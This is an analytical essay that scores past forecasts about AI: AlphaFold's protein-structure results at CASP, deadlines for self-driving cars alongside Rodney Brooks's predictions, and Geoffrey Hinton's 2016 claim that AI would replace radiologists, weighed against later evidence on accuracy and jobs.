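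DeepMind entered CASP in 2018 with the first AlphaFold and scored about 58. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who also competed, put the gain at about 1.8 times the recent average and called it roughly "two CASPs in one". The runner-up improved by almost exactly that average.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87 on the hardest, 25 points above the next best predictions. Other groups beat it on only four targets.

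AlphaFold 2 had a very different design from its predecessor. Both programs started by searching databases for related sequences. The first AlphaFold, like its rivals, reduced these to statistics about pairs of positions. A neural network used the statistics to predict distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure looked for a shape that fitted the distances. In AlphaFold 2, one network extracted information directly from the sequences, and another turned it into coordinates for every atom. The program then ran the resulting structure through the process again to improve it, as *AlphaFold 2 is here* describes. DeepMind trained the whole system together on about 170,000 known structures, so an error in the final shape led to corrections at every stage.

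Very little of this involved simulating the physical forces that make a protein fold. In 2008 CASP's organisers added a category for refining rough models because they thought getting every atom right would require physics-based methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues now think this assumption was wrong. Like Levy with Go, the organisers had good reasons to doubt the methods of the time but did not foresee how much a program could learn from examples.

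### Which forecast was missed

DeepMind's announcement quoted the structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan as saying that the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted" (DeepMind, 2020). His comparison was hypothetical, because very few people had made a prediction with a date. There seems to be no dated forecast on record from CASP's organisers, or from anyone before 2018.

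In December 2018, AlQuraishi wrote that if progress continued at AlphaFold's pace, then "perhaps in two CASPs", meaning by 2022, the average score on the hardest targets would reach about 85 and people could call the problem solved for the overall fold. He added that there was no real reason to expect that pace to continue without new ideas. Two other forecasts from the period probably weren't independent of his. Working from AlQuraishi's post, automatic-ally (2018) estimated in *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* that about two more gains of the same size would take the score to its maximum. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) gave the same four-year timeline and the same 85%.

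AlphaFold 2 scored around 85 on the hardest targets in 2020, so AlQuraishi's written forecast was two years too slow. Without DeepMind, it could easily have been too fast. The next best predictions for those targets scored about 62, behind the 71 or 72 that a steady climb from 58 to 85 would have reached by then.

Extending the trend from before AlphaFold gives a larger miss. The best score on the hardest targets was rising by about 10 points per contest, so someone who extended that line from 40 in 2016 would have expected 85 in about 2025, five years too late. Forecasters would have had little reason to say "decades" unless they relied on the decade before 2012, when scores were flat, or thought that the physics had to be understood first.

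AlQuraishi remembers making a bigger mistake than the one he published. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020), he recalled that in 2018 he had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s, though he admitted he never wrote this down. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed that the median score would be about 80. Some readers cited his 2018 post as a correct prediction, but he replied that it "most certainly" was not.

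His surprise was clearly genuine, and so was that of CASP's organisers. One of them, co-founder John Moult, introduced the 2020 scores with the word "astonishingly". But as with AlphaGo, surprise voiced afterwards is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded beforehand, and people who half expected the result had less reason to write about it. Faulty memory is probably a smaller problem, since hindsight bias usually makes people remember being less surprised than they were.

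The work researchers chose to do may be better evidence of what they expected than what they said. One doctoral student had chosen structure prediction as a research topic, believing that a solution would take many groups several more years, and wrote within days of the announcement that they might have to change topics. AlQuraishi said that the result had made parts of his research programme obsolete. People rarely plan years of work on a problem they expect someone else to solve soon. Still, these choices show only that researchers expected the problem to last a few more years.

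Forecasting sites add little evidence. Metaculus users forecast *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021). On another Metaculus question, 296 people put the chance of a breakthrough in structure prediction before 2031 at 99%, but they could revise their forecasts after AlphaFold 2, so that figure is no evidence of foresight.

This case is in one respect harder to explain away than Go, because everyone in structure prediction knew in December 2018 that DeepMind was competing, whereas Go specialists had not known that a rich laboratory would take up their problem. AlQuraishi warned that DeepMind's engineering skill might not produce a second jump, since "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once", but the second jump was larger than the first.

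The inference from protein structure prediction to human-level AI is less secure. When adamShimi (2020) shared DeepMind's announcement on LessWrong, one commenter called it "another update in favor of shorter timelines", like AlphaGo. But DeepMind chose both problems, so the two successes are weaker evidence than two independent cases would be. AlQuraishi pointed out that DeepMind prefers problems with clear objectives and ways of keeping score, which scientific problems almost never have. Structure prediction had a contest every two years and 170,000 worked examples. A forecaster could reasonably expect faster progress on similar problems without moving every AI forecast earlier.

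### What "solved" covered

People use "protein folding" for several problems. AlQuraishi listed five: predicting the shape of one compact section of a protein, the shape of a whole protein, the shape of a complex of several proteins, the different shapes that one protein can take, and the process by which a chain folds. AlphaFold 2 had largely solved the first two. CASP's press release, quoted in IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*, called complexes "a next frontier", and progress on them in 2020 was small. Most proteins work in combination with others, so biologists had reason to object to headlines saying that the folding problem was solved.

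AlQuraishi thought the objection was partly semantic. He expected complexes to be easier than single proteins had been, because researchers now knew what kind of method worked. The folding process was still a scientific mystery that might take "5 years, or 10, or 100" to solve, and he did not expect DeepMind to make a comparable advance on it in less than five years.

Both expectations have held up well. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that predictions for most single proteins in the 2024 contest were probably about as accurate as experiments can verify. Predictions for complexes improved enormously in 2022 but could still be better. Results for proteins with several shapes are generally poor unless a similar structure is already known, and deep learning has yet to overtake older methods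 for predicting RNA structures. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which gave Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, also treats structure prediction and the folding process as separate problems.

Teams were still competing to predict the structures of protein complexes in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report for Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and Tianjin's supercomputing centre took several first places at that month's CASP in Rome, including for predicting immune-system complexes and the number of copies of each protein in a complex. The team's program ran several prediction engines side by side and selected the best result.

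A sceptic who says AI has not solved protein folding and an enthusiast who says it has may therefore agree on all the facts. Scoring a forecast about "protein folding" requires knowing which of the five problems the forecaster meant.

### Medicines

The result spread quickly among researchers. In December 2020 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya predicted on a podcast that DeepMind would "spend years before this sees the light of day", but DeepMind published the code about seven months later. His co-host David Friedberg said that someone else would replicate the program within 24 months, and by July 2022 a team at the Chinese company Baidu had done so. Hassabis reports that DeepMind has since released predicted structures for some 200 million proteins and that more than three million researchers use them. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, May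 2026) describes a far larger open atlas made with a program called ESMFold2.

In 2021, 127 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 90% chance that a company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, would win the 2022 contest. Alphabet's DeepMind did not enter, although nearly all the leading teams used AlphaFold or a variant of it. An essay on Metaculus had put the chance at 40%, because its author thought Alphabet might prefer to work on drugs. As with Go, the technical question was easier to forecast than what a company would want to do.

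Forecasts about medicine were mostly too vague to score. A LessWrong commenter cited *Nature*'s statement that accurate prediction would "enable quicker and more advanced drug discovery", which has no date. Another commenter, John Wentworth, predicted that AlphaFold would not make much difference to biology or medicine. He argued that biologists mainly need to know which reactions a protein takes part in and how fast they run, and that they can learn little about either from its shape. He looks wrong about biology, given how many researchers use the structures, although the number of users is only a rough measure of what they have discovered. It is still unclear whether he was right about medicine.

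When asked whether structure prediction would change drug discovery, AlQuraishi said it "most likely" would not in the short term. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of proteins on their own, but chemists usually need to see a protein with a drug molecule attached. They also often need atoms placed to within a fraction of an ångström, and in half of AlphaFold 2's 2020 predictions, even the protein's backbone was off by more than 1.6 ångströms on average. By 2024, deep learning was better than older methods at predicting how drug-like molecules bind, but it still often fell short of experimental accuracy.

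His main reason, which was unrelated to accuracy, was that most of the cost of a new drug comes after the early stage where structures help, when companies have to find out what the molecule does in a living body. If a medicine takes twelve years from the choice of a target to approval, and one of those years goes to finding the target's structure, a program that finds the structure in an afternoon cuts the total to about eleven years.

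So far AlQuraishi's answer has been right. Hassabis's account of the decade mentions work on malaria vaccines but names no medicine already available to patients. Anyone who expected AlphaFold to transform the supply of new drugs within five years was too optimistic, even though the scientific result itself came sooner than forecast. But many of the hopeful statements of 2020 had no deadline, so it is too early to count them as misses. On the timetable above, a project that started from an AlphaFold structure in 2021 would deliver its drug in 2032.

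## Self-driving cars

Promises about self-driving cars usually had deadlines, unlike many of the hopes for AlphaFold and medicine. Between 2017 and 2021, several of those deadlines passed before the cars arrived. But by late 2026 driverless taxis were giving more than a million rides a month in California alone, and one leading sceptic's forecast looked too pessimistic by several years.

### What the companies promised

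In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that you could "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could experience self-driving cars. *Google Is Known for Setting Ambitious Targets for Itself* reported that he also said he was reluctant to "overpromise". A few days later, Naughton's (2012) newspaper column, *Google's self-guided car isn't just about automobiles*, described a firmer plan to bring the cars to market in five years.

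In a 2015 TED talk, Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, said that his eldest son, then 11, would be old enough for a driving test in about four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" (MyJoyOnline). People still quote this promise. That October he called it a "goal" (Levin, 2015, *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*). In a more careful but less famous forecast that January, he said he expected members of the public to be using test cars on public roads in two to five years, and he refused to give a date for mass use (Claims Journal, 2015, *Google Expects Driverless Cars on Public Roads in 2 to 5 Years*).

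In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted "complete autonomy in approximately two years". *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reports that he meant a car less likely to crash than a human driver, and that he expected regulators to take at least another year. Fifteen months earlier he had said five or six years. According to Electrek (2015), Musk had suggested measuring AI's acceleration by whether one's predictions were "coming closer in" each year. By that measure AI was speeding up dramatically, but the measure turned out to reflect Musk's confidence. In November 2018 he expected full self-driving the next year, and in July 2023 he expected it later that year.

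In August 2016, Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, announced that Ford would be "mass-producing vehicles with full autonomy in five years" (Gritzinger, 2016, *'Driver Not Required' by 2021, Ford Says*). But the cars would start as taxis, and sales to individuals would follow an unspecified number of years later (Los Angeles Times, 2016, *In race to get driverless cars on the road, Ford speeds ahead*). Fields also said that the car would drive itself "in a predefined area" (Lui, 2017, *Ford Wants Its Own Fully Self-Driving Car by 2021*). Engineers call this Level 4 autonomy, whereas a Level 5 car could drive anywhere that a person can.

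Musk made his most famous promise in April 2019, when he told investors that "next year for sure" Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road. According to Deccan Chronicle, he made two separate claims that day. He said that driverless Tesla taxis would operate in some American markets in 2020 and that over a million Teslas would have self-driving hardware by then. He reached the figure of a million robotaxis by assuming that new software would turn customers' cars into taxis.

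| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people can experience the cars | 2017 | Partly met: a few could, in a trial with safety drivers |
| Urmson, January 2015: the public uses test cars | 2017 to 2020 | Met |
| Urmson, 2015: his son needs no licence | 2019 | Missed |
| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy | 2017 | Missed |
| Ford, 2016: mass production of driverless cars | 2021 | Missed: Ford never launched one |
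| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed: Tesla had none |

The prediction of "self-driving cars by 2020" came true in one place. In October 2020, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened driverless rides to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

### Forecasts from people with less to sell

The promises in the table are poor evidence of what informed people believed, because they all came from people who were raising money, selling cars or trying to appear ahead of their rivals. From 2016, Tesla sold a feature called "Full Self-Driving Capability" while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Investors sued over Musk's statements, and a judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery".

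Other forecasts from the time gave later dates. Levin reported in 2015 that most car executives thought a commercial self-driving car was at least a decade away, and Leftlane News' *Musk* put the consensus among established car makers at 2025 to 2030. The car makers also had a stake, since they made their living from cars that people drive, but their forecast was the most accurate. Waymo was running taxis in five major cities in 2025. A car that private buyers can send anywhere without supervising it is still not on sale, so the later end of the range is still untested. Ford's promised date of 2021 was earlier than its industry's consensus, and the promise came after Google's progress had, in Levin's words, "lit a fire under" the car makers.

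Dated forecasts from people with no stake are harder to find. According to the World Economic Forum's *The move to a driverless future* (2015), Karl Brauer, an analyst at the car-pricing firm Kelley Blue Book, said that self-driving cars could become a reality within five years. Brauer was not selling a self-driving car, but his timetable was similar to Google's. An analyst who gets most of his information from developers can easily pick up their optimism. Analysts who stuck to the details did better. Within days of Ford's announcement, Alexander (2016) pointed out in *Ford Sets a Date for Its Autonomous Vehicle Future* that the company was promising only Level 4 and that individuals would have to wait several years longer.

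The most useful independent record is from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who published dated predictions in January 2018. He has founded robot companies, but none that makes self-driving cars. When people took Musk to be promising a million driverless Tesla taxis in 2020, Brooks correctly predicted that there would be none. Kai-Fu Lee was also skeptical, despite being a large investor in Chinese AI companies, and offered to eat the million taxis if they appeared.

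### Why the last part took longest

Vehicles were already driving themselves in demonstrations by the late 1980s. Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck in 1986, and a year later Brooks heard the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announce that a vehicle had driven itself along an autobahn at 90 kilometres an hour. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode in one of Google's cars in about 2014. It drove perfectly around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close.

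In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy explained the delay as a "march of nines", in which each nine of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, one that works 99.9% of the time has three, and so on. The table applies these rates to the 1,528,823 driverless rides that Waymo gave in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

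| Trips without a failure | Failures in 1,528,823 trips | Units of work |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 152,882 | 1 |
| 99% | 15,288 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1,529 | 3 |
| 99.99% | 153 | 4 |
| 99.999% | 15 | 5 |

If each tenfold cut in a self-driving car's failure rate takes the same amount of work, engineers have done only a fifth of the work needed to reach 99.999% reliability when the car completes nine trips out of ten. The first cut raises the success rate by 90 percentage points and the fifth by only 0.009. The car therefore looks nearly finished early on, and progress then seems to stall even though each cut removes nine tenths of the remaining failures.

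Human drivers achieve roughly five nines of reliability. Patel put their rate at one mistake per 400,000 miles. (He also gave it as one every seven years, but that would mean driving 57,000 miles a year, several times what a typical American drives.) Waymo's rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026. For trips of that length, Patel's rate is one mistake in about 94,000 trips, or a success rate of 99.999%.

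Karpathy thought his team at Tesla had gone through two or three nines in five years, or 1.7 to 2.5 years for each. At that pace, the four nines between 90% and 99.999% take seven to ten years. Someone who applied this to the perfect ride of 2014 would have forecast a finished product between 2021 and 2024, which is much better than most of the companies' forecasts. But Karpathy worked out the pace afterwards and was unsure of it, and one perfect ride doesn't show that a car succeeds 90% of the time. The rule that every nine takes the same amount of work is also a rough impression from one project.

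The later nines of reliability are hard to reach because the remaining failures come from rare events. Suppose an event occurs once in a million miles, which is more than most people drive in a lifetime. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have encountered it about 33 times. A small test fleet might not encounter it for years, leaving engineers with no examples to learn from. Proving that a car is safe enough also takes a lot of driving. To be 95% confident that a car makes fewer than one mistake per 400,000 miles, engineers need about 1.2 million miles without a mistake, and a major software change may mean starting again.

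Musk understood much of this in 2015. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," he told Korosec, and he dismissed a rival's home-made self-driving car because it could not handle billions of "corner cases". He still expected his own engineers to handle them in two years. He had correctly identified the difficulty but had no good way to estimate how long it would take to overcome.

It is unclear how far Karpathy's argument applies to other uses of AI. He thinks it covers software that has to be secure, where a single error can expose millions of people's data, but not casual programming. Patel objected that much of the decade went into teaching cars to recognise objects and cope with unfamiliar situations, which current AI models can already do, so putting AI to work in a new field might be more like taking a self-driving car to a new city, which is difficult but does not take ten years.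 Karpathy replied that he was not sure how much of this today's models already provide.

Self-driving companies also disagree about this. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into steering. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says the company tried such systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard on their own. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, since its lead comes from more than 15 years of testing.

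### Where the cars are in late 2026

In late 2023, California suspended the robotaxi service of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, but Waymo kept expanding.

Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 Waymo cities at the start of September. In October, the head of Google's parent company said there were 15. Waymo opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa that month (*From the road*, 2026). It also reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week. In September, its busiest month in California, Waymo provided about 357,000 paid rides a week there, 50% more than a year earlier.

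The growth has been uneven. Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May after several safety incidents and began to return them at the end of July. On 4 July, its cars caused traffic jams lasting several hours across the north of San Francisco as people gathered to watch fireworks. Waymo gave 3% fewer rides in California in the third quarter than in the second, and the share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars around to prepare for new areas.

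People still help the cars remotely. Waymo's staff dealt with 161,824 stops in California that quarter, about four for every 100 rides. If each stop counted as a failure, the service would be about 96% reliable, short of its second nine. Over the same period Waymo reported 201 collisions, including very minor ones, or about one for every 20,000 rides. By that measure it is 99.995% reliable, between the fourth nine and the fifth. The gap shows how useful remote help is. A car that stops and waits for instructions causes a delay instead of a crash, so Waymo could start a service long before its software could handle everything alone. In McKinsey's *'The inflection point has arrived'*, a Waymo executive cites the company's own analysis that its cars are 70 to 90% safer than cars with human drivers, depending on the measure.

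Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and began removing them in January 2026. By mid-November it was running cars without monitors in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. On 4 December it had 1,958 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas, about 0.2% of the million Musk had promised for 2020. He forecasts "dozens of major cities" for the end of 2026.

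Karpathy says that self-driving is "not even near done", because he will consider it done only when people no longer need a driving licence. In 2015, Urmson's goal was for his son not to need one. Waymo is a success by the standard of Urmson's January forecast, but it is still far from meeting that goal.

### Scoring Brooks

In most of his 2018 forecasts, Brooks predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In mid-2026 he graded them in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, including some whose dates had not yet arrived. The table gives his main forecasts about driverless taxis and streets, with results as of early December 2026.

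| Forecast | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points | 2021 or later | Right, unless the Phoenix suburbs count |
| Taxi services in ten major US cities | 2025 or later | Right: Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Taxi services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 or later | Open, but probably right |
| A taxi service with free choice of pick-up and destination, even in a limited area | 2032 or later | Too slow on an ordinary reading |
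| Taxis on every street in Greenwich Village and Cambridgeport | 2035 or later | Open |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 to 2031 | Open, but probably too fast |

Brooks has already marked the 50-city forecast as correct, although its date has not arrived, because he does not believe Waymo can go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. He is probably right. Waymo has since reached 15 cities, but it would still have to more than triple that in a year. The exact count depends on city boundaries, since several of the hundred biggest cities are suburbs of others.

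The 2032 forecast matters most for Brooks's reputation as a sceptic. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, and riders choose where to go within its service area. On an ordinary reading, Brooks's date was more than seven years too late. He does not concede this, because in 2018 everyone was promising cars that would drive themselves, and he counts three groups of people who keep Waymo's cars running. Customer agents answer calls from passengers, remote staff tell a car to ignore a broken traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open.

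Brooks has a point that the service needs more human labour than the word "driverless" suggests. But in 2019 he published three criteria for an autonomous taxi: it has no safety driver in the car, it takes paying members of the public to destinations they choose, and it shares ordinary streets with human drivers. Waymo's service meets all three, and he did not exclude remote help. In the 2026 review he also agreed to count taxis with remote operators towards his 50-city forecast, to make the test harder for himself. Applying the same rule to the 2032 forecast would turn it into a miss.

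His record also looks better because of how he worded his forecasts. A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so it can never be marked wrong for being too optimistic. Brooks acknowledges this problem. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to mark them as not wrong. His forecasts that something will happen by a given date are riskier, and the one about a ban on human drivers looks likely to fail because hardly any city has considered a ban.

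Brooks has since made a new ten-year forecast. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, he says that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether self-driving succeeds in the United States, that "no one else matters", and that the key measure will be how often people have to intervene. Waymo's remote stops were 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Tesla's expansion may test his claim that only Waymo and Zoox matter.

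### Is driving a lower bound on human-level AI?

In May 2019 Brooks used self-driving cars to argue that human-level AI was much further off than many people thought. The argument in *AGI Has Been Delayed* is a short deduction:

- A human-level AI would be able to drive a car at least as well as a person, so it cannot arrive before self-driving cars do.
- Urmson, who had worked on self-driving cars for over ten years, says they are 30 to 50 years away.
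- Human-level AI is therefore at least 30 to 50 years away, which means 2049 at the earliest.

The conclusion follows only if "self-driving" means the same thing in the first two steps. The first step is about capability, but Urmson was forecasting deployment. In the interview reproduced in The Verge Today's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars*, he expected "small-scale deployments in the next five years", followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Replacing a country's cars takes decades even after the technology works, because people keep their cars for years and factories have to build the replacements. If the deduction used Urmson's date for the first deployments, it would show only that human-level AI could not arrive before about 2024.

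A reader made this objection in a comment on the essay, quoting four of Urmson's interviews. Brooks replied that the reader was "mining words" and that Urmson clearly thought Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away. None of the quoted statements mentions Level 5. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes another interview, in which Urmson expected cars in a handful of cities in five to ten years and "everywhere" in 30 to 50. That is closer to Brooks's reading, but it still describes how widely the cars will have spread.

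Urmson's forecasts were also a weak basis for a deduction. In March 2019 he predicted tens of thousands of self-driving vehicles within five years, and Brooks rightly doubted that they would arrive by 2021, the date Urmson's partners had wanted. By December he expected only "the first few hundred or thousand" in five years, according to Sequoia Capital's *MEET Chris* (2019). That forecast was about right for the industry, since Waymo had around 600 vehicles in 2020 and 2,000 in August 2025, but Urmson's own company, Aurora, switched to trucks.

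Even if both premises were true, they would not establish Brooks's conclusion that the experts interviewed in a recent book by Martin Ford were "wildly optimistic" about human-level AI. The experts' average date was 2099, which is consistent with Urmson's range of 2049 to 2069 as a lower bound. Brooks's conclusion also requires human-level AI to take far longer than self-driving. He believed it would, but the example of cars does not show this.

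Whether driving is a lower bound depends on the definition of human-level AI. If it means everything a person can do, the first premise is correct, and the lack of a car that can drive anywhere shows that human-level AI has not arrived, but not how far away it is. If it means a system that can do nearly all intellectual work, driving may not be part of the test. A self-driving car has to react within a fraction of a second using an onboard computer, and its mistakes can kill people. A system that writes programs or checks legal documents can run in a data centre, take several minutes over an answer and try again if the first attempt fails. Such a system could surpass people at most intellectual work and still be unable to drive on a snowy mountain road.

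## AI and the work of radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later shared a Nobel Prize in Physics, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Reading scans looks easier to automate than driving, because the images are already digital and a program rarely has to react within a fraction of a second. Yet ten years later, American hospitals are offering more radiology training posts than ever. People now cite the forecast, along with the promises about self-driving cars, as evidence that AI changes working life more slowly than its inventors expect.

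### What Hinton said

Hinton spoke in Toronto on 27 October 2016, at a conference on the business of machine learning organised by the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He said people should stop training radiologists now because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The New Republic also quotes his next line: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

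Later accounts often leave out Hinton's ten-year figure. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), a *New York Times* article, mentions only five years, although Hinton had repeated the longer figure to Mukherjee for *AI versus MD* (2017). In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton recalls predicting that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". That is bolder than his 2016 forecast that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists, which could come true without hospitals letting it take over.

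The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what neural networks could learn. He knew much less about what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors order and what the law allows, and the advice depended on those too. It still had some logic, because American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school. A doctor who started in 2016 would have qualified at about the time Hinton expected machines to be better at diagnosis. Gans found the argument compelling, and none of the other AI researchers on stage objected.

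Radiologists were less convinced. A month later, Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital told a conference of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that AI would strengthen the profession rather than make it obsolete, according to RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016). Dreyer had an obvious stake in the answer, but his prediction held for the following decade.

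### Does AI read scans better?

"Better than radiologists" could mean better at spotting one disease on one kind of scan, or at interpreting whatever scans come in. Hinton was right almost at once by the narrow standard. Deena Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (*Works in Progress*) that a program released in 2017 could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But a radiologist looking at the same X-ray also checks for broken ribs, tumours and much else, while most radiology programs still look for a single finding.

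The best evidence comes from breast screening. Most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Both gave false alarms to 1.5% of women without cancer. AI also cut the reading work by 44%. The trial is strong evidence that radiologists do better with AI than without it, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

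The results are more mixed when AI reads alone. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies and found an average AUC of 0.89, which means that AI would rate a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without cancer 89% of the time. Only three of the studies also measured radiologists' AUC. AI scored higher than radiologists in two of them (0.84 to 0.81 and 0.80 to 0.74) and lower in the third (0.83 to 0.93). According to *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, AI scored higher than radiologists who read selected scans for a study, but about the same as radiologists' original readings in real screening.

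General-purpose AI models have improved quickly on harder problems. In *Radiology's Last Exam*, a test from India's CRASH Lab, models and radiologists diagnose difficult cases from several kinds of scan. The table combines results from *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, and The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

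| Test | Radiologists | Best AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, September 2025 | 83% correct (trainees 45%) | GPT-5: 30% |
| The same cases, November 2025 | 83% correct (trainees 45%) | Gemini 3 Pro: 51% |
| 200 cases, 2026, scored for accuracy and confidence | 988.7 of 2,000 points | Claude Fable 5: 758 points |

In the 2026 version, a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone. The remaining gap was mostly in knowing when not to answer, which matters in medicine because a doctor may act on a confident mistake.

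A working radiologist also has to describe everything important on a scan. *RadMatch* (2026) compared reports written by AI models with reference reports. The best models made about two significant errors per report on chest X-rays of emergency patients and inpatients, which had an average of 2.9 significant findings each. They made 0.37 per report on a collection of mostly normal X-rays. CT scans were much harder. In 38 of 41 tests, the model's reports were worse than a standard template.

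Hinton's forecast about reading scans came true within five years for some individual findings. For reading scans in general, it had not come true even by the ten-year deadline in October 2026, although the gap in accuracy on difficult cases is now small.

### Why a good score may not carry over

Mousa reports that a program's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. A program learns whatever separates sick patients from healthy ones in its training scans, including features unrelated to the disease. If a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, a program could score well there partly by recognising images from that machine. That clue would be useless in a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

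Developers also tend to train programs on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, so the programs have more trouble with faint or unusual cases. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Testing before a program goes on sale often misses such problems. Of the programs in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. Ciurescu and colleagues estimate that the AUC in a new breast screening programme could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73, clearly worse than an average radiologist, to 0.96, nearly perfect.

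Doctors may also work differently when they have a program's help. American clinics adopted an earlier generation of mammogram software after it did well in trials, and by 2010 doctors were using it for about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted it did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seemed to take the lack of a prompt as a sign that the scan was clear. The Swedish trial suggests that newer programs avoid the worst of these problems, at least in breast screening.

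### What happened to the jobs

The advice to stop training radiologists looks much worse than the forecast about reading scans. According to Mousa, American programmes offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology posts in 2025, and vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports 1,478 posts in 2026, including posts in scan-guided procedures, up 5% from the year before, although fewer doctors applied. Lohr found that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400.

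Radiologists' average pay reached $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015, or about a tenth more after inflation. If American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and turned away roughly 1,000 trainees a year, the country would now have about 5,000 fewer qualified radiologists.

The Royal College of Radiologists, which represents the profession, estimates that Britain is short of 2,300 radiologists, according to Digital Health's *AI underused where it could deliver productivity gains, says RCR* (2026). But a shortage doesn't guarantee jobs. AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce* reports that 36% of British radiology departments had a freeze on hiring radiologists in 2025, up from 19% a year earlier.

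Employment held up even though AI products became common. By 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had cleared more than 700 AI programs for radiology. But about 60% of them were for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. Mousa cites an estimate from 2024 that 48% of radiologists used any AI. In Britain, AI had reached 75% of radiology departments by 2025, but AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* reports that AI wasn't reducing radiologists' workloads overall.

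### Why better reading did not mean fewer radiologists

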